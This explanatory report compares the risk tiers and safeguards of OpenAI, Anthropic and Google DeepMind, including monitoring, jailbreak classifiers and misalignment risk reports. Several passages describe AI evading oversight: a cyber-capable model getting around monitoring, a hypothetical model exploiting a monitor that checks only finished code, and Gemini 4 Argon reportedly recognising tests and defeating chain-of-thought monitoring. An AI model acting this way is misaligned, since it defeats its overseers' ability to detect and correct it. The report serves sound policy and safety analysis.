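The safeguards for a High model vary by domain. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model and protection against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use the model widely, because a model that is good at breaking into computers might get around OpenAI's monitoring. For self-improvement, High requires only the security controls.

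If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three domains, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The requirement applies during development because someone could steal the model, or the model itself could cause harm, before release.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no probability to that phrase. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the second version for connecting tests to safeguards more clearly than the first and for taking misaligned models inside the company seriously, but criticized it for giving no level of assurance and said it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The text would allow the Safety Advisory Group to approve a model whether it thought the model was 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent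 safe.

OpenAI described safeguards for High capability at some length in an appendix to the Framework but left those for Critical capability for later. It wrote in April 2025 that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the Framework before it had any.

### The version in force

GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity before OpenAI had published any update to the Framework. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's September 1 announcement of the Critical designation still linked to the April 2025 version. The company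 had apparently published no replacement by December 4, 2026, so the 2025 version remains in force.

Two other OpenAI documents could be mistaken for a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses the laws' thresholds for computing power and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In November the company posted *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting them after release.

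OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written policy. Since August, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, uses tools. If the monitoring system indicates that a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

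This requirement starts at "Sol capability", a comparison with a particular model, rather than at High or Critical. It would presumably apply to a stronger model whatever its rating in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI has not published a definition of "Sol capability".

### Both scales on one model

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity. The company does not appear to have announced which of its five stages the model has reached, so anyone who wants to assign it a stage has to use the stage definitions.

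Sol is at least an Agent by the short description, since it can use tools to take actions. The longer description requires it to work for several days on a user's behalf, and its cyber rating doesn't show whether it can. A model can reach High by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws, which may take it an hour. The rating also doesn't show whether Sol has reached stage 4, because breaking into a computer with a well-known technique doesn't require inventing anything.

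A system's stage doesn't determine its risk tier either. Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, takes actions and so fits the same short description as Sol. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists Operator among the systems whose safety findings the company had published by April 2025. That month, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Operator and Sol could therefore share a stage even though only Sol was at High in cybersecurity.

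A model could also reach High while still at stage 1. It meets the biological threshold if it gives novices enough help to create a known threat, which it could do entirely through conversation. Such a chatbot might be unable to book a flight or solve a hard physics problem, but OpenAI would still have to add safeguards before releasing it.

The Framework's closest match to stage 3 is the Research Category for acting over long periods without direction. That category has no High or Critical threshold, so an agent would not reach a risk tier just by managing a user's affairs for a month. If the agent also reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's planned response would be a report on the safeguards against its misbehaviour.

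OpenAI has since proposed a different arrangement for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on November 30, 2026. Developers would agree on thresholds of general capability and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. The main measure would be perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Under this plan, a model's place on a scale of progress would create safety duties for its developer, even if the model had reached no threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

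## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, from one ladder to separate thresholds

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are risk tiers, but they originally resembled a scale of progress. A higher number meant a more dangerous model, and for the first year it made sense to ask which level a model was at. Anthropic has since replaced this single scale in stages, through revisions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It still uses the term ASL, but only for safeguards it already has in place. It now judges its models against four separate thresholds without ASL numbers.

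### One number for the model and its safeguards

Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. It used "ASL" for both a kind of model and a set of protections, so an ASL-3 model was one that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The levels ran from ASL-1 to ASL-4 and above. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels "largely undefined", as Anthropic (2026) later put it, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below.

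That promise works best if dangerous abilities arrive together, one level at a time, but they may not. Anthropic originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the strength it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 deployment rules are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from making chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can copy itself may not help anyone make them.

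Anthropic also wanted its thresholds to serve as warnings. When a model reached an important one, the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act. It expected the highest levels to require protection against attackers working for states, which one company would struggle to provide, and it hoped governments would see the danger by then and help. A single rising number works well as a warning because the public can follow it without reading test results.

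### How abilities and safeguards came apart

Since version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, "ASL" has referred only to safeguards. Anthropic listed dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds, and stated which safeguards each one required. It made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 had two parts, a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights and a Deployment Standard against misuse, and a threshold could require one without the other. Self-copying became a "checkpoint", which meant more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically trigger a higher standard.

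The plans that Anthropic published on the same day give an idea of what an ASL is in practice. On the deployment side there were four layers:

- Access controls, with background checks on customers who had a good reason to use the model under looser restrictions.
- Classifiers that read users' prompts and the model's answers in real time, and could step in before an answer was finished.
- Slower monitoring afterwards, in which a small, cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model.
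- A rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

For security, Anthropic planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to require approval from several people for access to the real ones. Both lists describe safeguards rather than a model's capabilities, so a company could apply all of them to a weak model, though this would cost money and do little good.

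Version 2.0 also loosened the rules on testing. Version 1.0 had called for a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and the point of danger, and for a fixed share of computing power to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic found that it could not predict such margins with confidence. Its review of the first year also found that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

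Version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025, moved further away from levels. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It also split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress, and added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programs. A system might be able to do an entry-level researcher's work long before it could help a state weapons program, or the reverse.

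The thresholds' names still included level numbers. Anthropic's notes on the next update, version 2.2, discuss both "CBRN-3" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and "AI R&D-4" (automated AI research) as thresholds that required the ASL-3 Security Standard. A reader who saw that a model had reached AI R&D-4 could easily have mistaken it for an ASL-4 model.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining higher levels

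Anthropic dropped its plan for higher levels in Version 3.0 (February 24, 2026). By then it had some experience of a level working as intended, since it had switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It reported that the cost had been reasonable and that having to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. But it gave three reasons to think the same method would fail at higher levels.

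The first was that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it called the "zone of ambiguity". Its example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

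Second, the alarm hadn't prompted the action it was meant to. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A company that wasn't sure it had crossed a threshold was also in a weak position to demand action from others.

Third, a company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which has its own scale for grading the security of model weights. RAND described SL5, the grade meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

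These reasons reinforce each other. A company that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold can add safeguards as a precaution if they are cheap, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. But if the next safeguards are ruinously expensive or can't be built, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund, in their analysis for GovAI, report this incentive as part of the case for the change, because under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could force Anthropic to pause.

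Anthropic still uses the term ASL, but more narrowly, to describe the safeguards it maintains for existing models. This is according to the current wording of a short appendix that has been in the policy since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For future abilities, the company considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

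### Four thresholds and two sets of measures

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest, lists four thresholds. For each, Anthropic states what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
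| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | The same, even for well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
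| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research in key domains | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test the models' alignment and improve its own search for jailbreaks | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders with full access, nor the models themselves are likely to cause catastrophic harm |

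The first two rows concern the same kind of weapon at different levels of difficulty, but the third isn't a harder version of the second, so the rows don't form a ladder. The third also depends on how a system is used, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could cross this threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successor, and fall well short of it in a shop that uses it to answer customers' emails.

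The two right-hand columns can differ widely. For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need security at about RAND's SL4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, this was the ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic itself would have to meet. It is now a recommendation, and the company's own commitment starts from ASL-3. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop a developer's chief executive from getting around the developer's rules on use, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

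Anthropic puts its nearer-term goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades itself on these public targets and says they are not hard commitments. Some are specific enough to check. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty (a program that pays people to find flaws) combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic designed the comparison and graded the result itself.

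Anthropic has begun to write the arguments called for in the industry column for its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes one on misalignment. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the whole assessment.

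An argument of this kind is easier to attack than a checklist, because a critic can pick out the claim that looks weakest. It is also harder for a company to fail, because deciding whether an argument is strong enough takes more judgment than checking whether a control exists, and for now the company making the argument usually decides. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good assessment looks like. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments pass.

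### The two weapons thresholds

The first two thresholds are also called CB-1 and CB-2, though Anthropic doesn't use those labels in the policy itself. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe.

CB-2 concerns a different attacker, a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks one of the few people, perhaps hundreds worldwide, who know how to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist, so that the team can complete every step from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023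 as the baseline.

A model that answers doctoral-level biology questions may therefore be far from CB-2, because the team already has people who can answer them. In the earlier formula for uplift, the main concern with CB-1 is *N*, the number of people who might try. Anthropic has said that the older version of this threat depends on large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. With CB-2, *N* is small and the concern is *D*, the damage from a single success.

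In version 3.0, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of categories without explanation. Williams and Freund guess this may mean that Anthropic no longer thinks these weapons are likely to cause a catastrophe. In version 3.3, on May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold to follow the threat more closely, so CB-2 verdicts from before and after that date address slightly different questions.

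In practice, Anthropic's approach to CB-1 has changed little since 2025. Anthropic can't rule out that its stronger models can help a novice follow a known method, so it keeps ASL-3 protections on them. This precaution doesn't settle whether those models meet CB-2, which concerns replacing a world expert.

### Which ASL is this model?

People still ask which ASL a model is at, a question that had a proper answer in 2023. Today "ASL-3" indicates at most which protections Anthropic applies, and only approximately, because Anthropic promises measures at least as strong as the original ones and says that the specifics may change. Two models released a year apart could both run under ASL-3 protections but have rather different classifiers.

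To know which dangerous abilities a model has, one needs a separate answer for each threshold, and sometimes the answer isn't about the model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its automated research threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a single number for Mythos 5.2 could not express both.

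No model has reached ASL-4 because Anthropic never finished defining that level and later stopped planning to. ASL-3 safeguards, which came into use in May 2025, were still the named standard in the policy of July 2026. Even a model that crossed the novel-weapons threshold would get protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 under the company's plan. The lack of an ASL-4 model therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's models stopped advancing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported an outside analysis by METR, which found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

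The missing label doesn't mean that the models are safe, either. By staying at ASL-3 under the old policy, Anthropic would have been claiming that its models hadn't reached the next set of thresholds. It makes no such claim under the current policy, so readers have to look in the Risk Reports and system cards for that information.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped wording that many people had read as a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind, and most of the argument over the new version has been about that removal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), like the version before it, called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier argued for "if-then commitments", acknowledged that the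 move away from an implied promise to pause was its biggest change.

People disagree about how firm the promise had ever been. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In version 1.0 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, written from inside the company but in a personal capacity, similarly argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, although readers could easily get the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably.

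This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it does little to excuse Anthropic's earlier conduct. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the pledge look more binding than it was, and they add that the company failed to correct that impression. Anthropic had more than two years to draw attention to the footnote if it mattered that much.

Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a believable signal that something was wrong because it would have hurt the company. Publishing a Risk Report that rates the danger as unacceptably high and explains why Anthropic is going ahead anyway won't have the same effect. They also feared that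 other developers, many of whom had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

On closer study they took a more positive view. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and honour it, which the company believed would mean falling behind less careful rivals and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge and say why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and that the Risk Reports cover some models it uses only internally. The reports also explain why the company decided to go ahead, which no other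 leading developer then did in a structured way.

They still thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve the release of any model above a certain ability. They also argued that if no company can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. And they were uneasy about how much of the new system depends on the company's own word. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4, however, narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

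Anthropic replies to the critics that it hasn't given up the option to pause. In version 3.1 it added a statement that it may halt development or deployment whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. It also kept a duty to delay in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

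In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he could find no explanation of why Amodei expected Anthropic to notice if safe development had become impossible, or to stop once it had noticed. The objection is a good one because the company had said it found noticing difficult. A threshold, even a blurred one, at least specifies in advance the evidence that should change a developer's mind, while a promise to stop upon losing confidence leaves that judgment to the people with the most reason to stay confident.

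Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to work on safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This is more than many critics of version 3.0 would have predicted, though Anthropic itself decides how long the pause lasts.

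## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind researchers published the Levels of AGI, a scale of progress, in November 2023. Six months later, the company adopted a safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026. The framework's main risk tiers are critical capability levels (CCLs). Each CCL is a threshold in one domain at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

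None of these thresholds refers to the Levels of AGI. In the Framework, general ability mainly helps staff decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it doesn't determine the result of the risk assessment. After a new round of training, staff look at the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. If it has improved a lot since its last full assessment, they may test it again.

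### From a path to harm to a threshold

To set its critical capability levels (CCLs), Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each, it then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in that way, and this set becomes the CCL.

Suppose the path is a criminal gang using a model to shut down a power company. The gang has to study the company's network, build attack tools, use them, and avoid getting caught. If it needs the model's help with all four, a model that excels at finding weak points but can't help hide an intrusion falls short of the threshold. Google's testers have used a similar breakdown. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes eight challenges that covered reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security (avoiding exposure).

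The threshold depends on which paths to harm Google DeepMind studied. If attackers find another path that requires fewer abilities, a model could become dangerous before it reaches the CCL.

### The three misuse thresholds

Google DeepMind has one CCL for each of three kinds of misuse.

| CCL | What a model at the threshold can do | Why the company recommends no higher security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Help people with low to medium resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm at a severe scale | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
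| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage after a theft |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at a severe scale | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |

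Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for all three, Security Level 2+. This level starts from the second grade on RAND's scale for protecting model weights and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, an insider-threat team, checks for tampering in the training data, and a 24-hour response to intrusions. Earlier versions of its framework recommended only the second grade.

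This is well below Level 4, which Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need for models that help create novel weapons. The gap exists partly because Anthropic's threshold concerns well-funded expert teams, while the CBRN CCL concerns people with fewer resources. The case for Level 2+ is weaker in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced state attackers might want such a model, but thinks the benefits of stronger protection probably don't justify the harm to innovation. This judgment assumes that defenders would adapt quickly enough after a theft.

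Google DeepMind added its manipulation CCL in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks five months earlier, so a model that was unusually good at changing people's minds could reach a risk tier at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI. Google DeepMind describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent" and expects it may change this CCL substantially.

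Google needs an approved safety case for a model at any of these thresholds only before it releases the model to outside users. It may keep training the model and using it internally without the release safeguards if it judges the weights secure enough. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, applies during development too.

Readers who know OpenAI's terms may misread the word "critical" in CCL. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold concerns help for people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. The thresholds can't be matched exactly because Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, doesn't quantify "severe" harm.

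### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets a warning level, called the alert threshold, slightly below each CCL. Its staff run "early warning evaluations", which test an AI model for the abilities in the company's threat models. They give the AI model extra tools and computing power to bring out what it can do.

A simple calculation shows how far below the CCL the alert should be. Let *c* be the test score at which experts would expect a model to reach the CCL, *r* the number of points that models gain per month, and *t* the number of months until the next assessment. The alert threshold then has to be no higher than

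*c − r × t.*

In an invented example, a model reaches the critical level at 80 points (*c*), scores rise by 5 points a month (*r*) and tests are 3 months apart (*t*), so the alert should come at 65. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company must either lower the alert to 50 or test every six weeks. Google DeepMind doesn't publish a formula like this, and an alert may also rest on experts' judgment. But the company plans to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if models improve so quickly that the margin becomes too small.

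When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, bring in outside experts if needed, and prepare a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards, but if the risk still looks acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the company may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy. Outsiders would need detailed test results to judge whether the company had a good reason for the change.

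### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Unlike an alert threshold, which only indicates that a CCL may be near, a TCL marks a danger that matters even if the model never gets closer to a CCL. The company scales its safeguards and its review of the remaining risk to this lesser harm, and it doesn't require a safety case.

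There are two TCLs so far. The one for CBRN covers the same people as the CCL, those with low to medium resources, but less damaging attacks. A model might reach the TCL by helping someone make a poison that could kill dozens of people, and the CCL by helping with a pathogen that could kill thousands. These numbers are a guess at what the company means. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research centre GovAI, supports the earlier threshold but criticizes the company for never explaining how "significant" differs from "severe" in practice.

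The other TCL is for stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details about where it is running, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. For example, a model that helps write Google's software might work out that an automated monitor checks only its finished code, and then do something harmful in an earlier step. A model reaches the TCL when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

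Google DeepMind has twice changed its approach to the risk that a model could undermine human control. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had two critical capability levels (CCLs) for "instrumental reasoning". A model reached the first when it became able to undermine human control, and the second when automated monitoring was no longer an adequate response. In version 3.0 (2025), the approach was still exploratory, and the company set no conditions for accepting the risk.

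Version 3.1 reclassifies this threshold from "critical" to "tracked", the lower kind, but requires more work from the company. Once a model reaches this TCL, staff must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including when employees use the model to build security systems or automate AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

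The GovAI analysis calls this definition vague and points out that the company doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached the TCL. Because the definition says "cannot rule out", uncertainty alone is enough to reach the threshold, which at least puts the burden of proof on the company. The company can still accept the risk without stronger safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it act against its operators.

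### Why "level 1" is not the bottom of a ladder

Google DeepMind has defined a single CCL for each misuse domain. It is called level 1, which suggests a series, but none of these domains has a level 2. A model below the threshold has not reached the CCL and is not considered to be at "level 0".

The Framework has no scale running from "CCL-0 through CCL-4", although one reference wiki lists the company's levels that way. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic numbered its AI Safety Levels upward from 1 and Google DeepMind's own Levels of AGI run from 0 to 5. A model at level 1 would have reached the only CCL in its domain, and the company would require a safety case for its release. Someone who trusted the wiki would probably take that model for a mild case with several worse levels above it.

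The wiki's version also implies that a model has one overall level. Under the Framework, a model could reach the cyber CCL without being close to the other two, just as a model can be at High in only one of OpenAI's domains. The numbers don't rank abilities even within a domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, there were two cyber thresholds in 2025, Cyber Autonomy Level 1 and Cyber Uplift Level 1. They measured different things, and neither was higher than the other. The two current thresholds for automated AI research, one for accelerating research and one for automating it, are also both called level 1.

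Even with the TCLs, the CCLs don't form an ordered scale. No TCL covers cyberattacks or manipulation, and the stealth TCL shares a domain with the CCLs for AI research but concerns a different ability. An accurate description of a model has to name the domain, the threshold, and whether the model has reached that threshold or only its alert threshold.

### Where the Gemini models stand

Google's published results show its Gemini models gradually approaching the thresholds, beginning with cybersecurity. A model covered in a November 2025 Future of Life Institute document had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but neither of the two cyber CCLs in place at the time. The same was true of Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of the document Google published with the model, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL in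 February 2026, and that safeguards remained active.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. In the executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a "significant step up" in the domains covered by the Framework. It could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. The summary does not list harmful manipulation among them. The company found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole.

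"Approaching" a CCL resembles the alert-threshold result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but "cannot rule out" is the usual language of a precautionary designation, and Google added safeguards in response. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz took the finding to mean that the model had potentially crossed key thresholds, and he called the report's table of them "very sloppy and confusing". The safest reading is that Google treated Argon as possibly at or near these thresholds without declaring that it had reached any. Google does not appear to have declared that any earlier Gemini model reached a CCL.

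The stealth result may be the most important of the three. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. It can also often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has an incentive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Both findings weaken the evidence from other tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The drop in performance is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that Argon still needs to reason openly on the hardest problems.

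Google released Argon in stages, first to selected cybersecurity specialists outside the company through the Fairwind Program. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get the model "without cyber guardrails" so they could use its full abilities to find and fix flaws.

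The general release followed on October 13, with three layers of real-time protection against attempts to get around the model's restrictions. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, one layer analyses each request in the context of the conversation, another looks for dangerous requests that seem harmless, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. The same model thus had different safeguards for different users. The Framework allows this because the company may consider how many people will use a model, and who they are, when it judges the remaining risk.

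Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, has no published CCL result. Google announced it in late October and again limited early access to cyber defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google reported that Carbon, tested without guardrails, scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8 per cent on a test of determining whether attackers could exploit them. These scores can't establish whether Carbon has reached the cyber CCL, because that also depends on how much more harm attackers could do with its help. On November 23, Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model with an entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its index of safety documents.

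## A safety plan written for one level of general capability

Google DeepMind does not use its Levels of AGI in its safety policy, but its research plan for AGI safety uses one of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for Exceptional AGI, level 4 on that scale, which performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two of the plan's thirty authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the Levels of AGI. The paper describes the plan as a research agenda and leaves many problems open.

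### Why level 4

The plan covers severe harm, meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity. With most technologies, a company can release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. Shah and colleagues think this approach is right for most AI risks but not for severe ones, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to prepare safeguards before they have good evidence about the systems that will need them, and some of that work may be useless.

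Aiming at one level limits this guesswork. Morris and colleagues placed most concerns about existential risk at Exceptional AGI (level 4) and Superhuman AGI, so level 4 is the lowest level at which a plan has to deal with them. A plan for a lower level would also avoid the hardest problem, which is checking work that few people could do themselves. About half of skilled adults perform at least as well as a system that has just reached Competent AGI, but only about 1 in 100 perform as well as one that has just reached level 4. A company with 200 skilled reviewers might therefore have two who could judge the level 4 system's work as equals.

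The plan does not cover superintelligence, which would be far beyond human ability. Shah and colleagues expect it to have abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and argue that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how an ability arises. They also postpone work on AI that edits its own weights and on goal drift, in which a system learns so much after training that its goals change.

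Shah and colleagues thought goal drift could wait because the models of early 2025 were still poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of this ability. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, which weakens their reason for waiting. They wanted developers to keep monitoring this ability to notice when goal drift became more plausible, and Astra's score is a good reason to check again.

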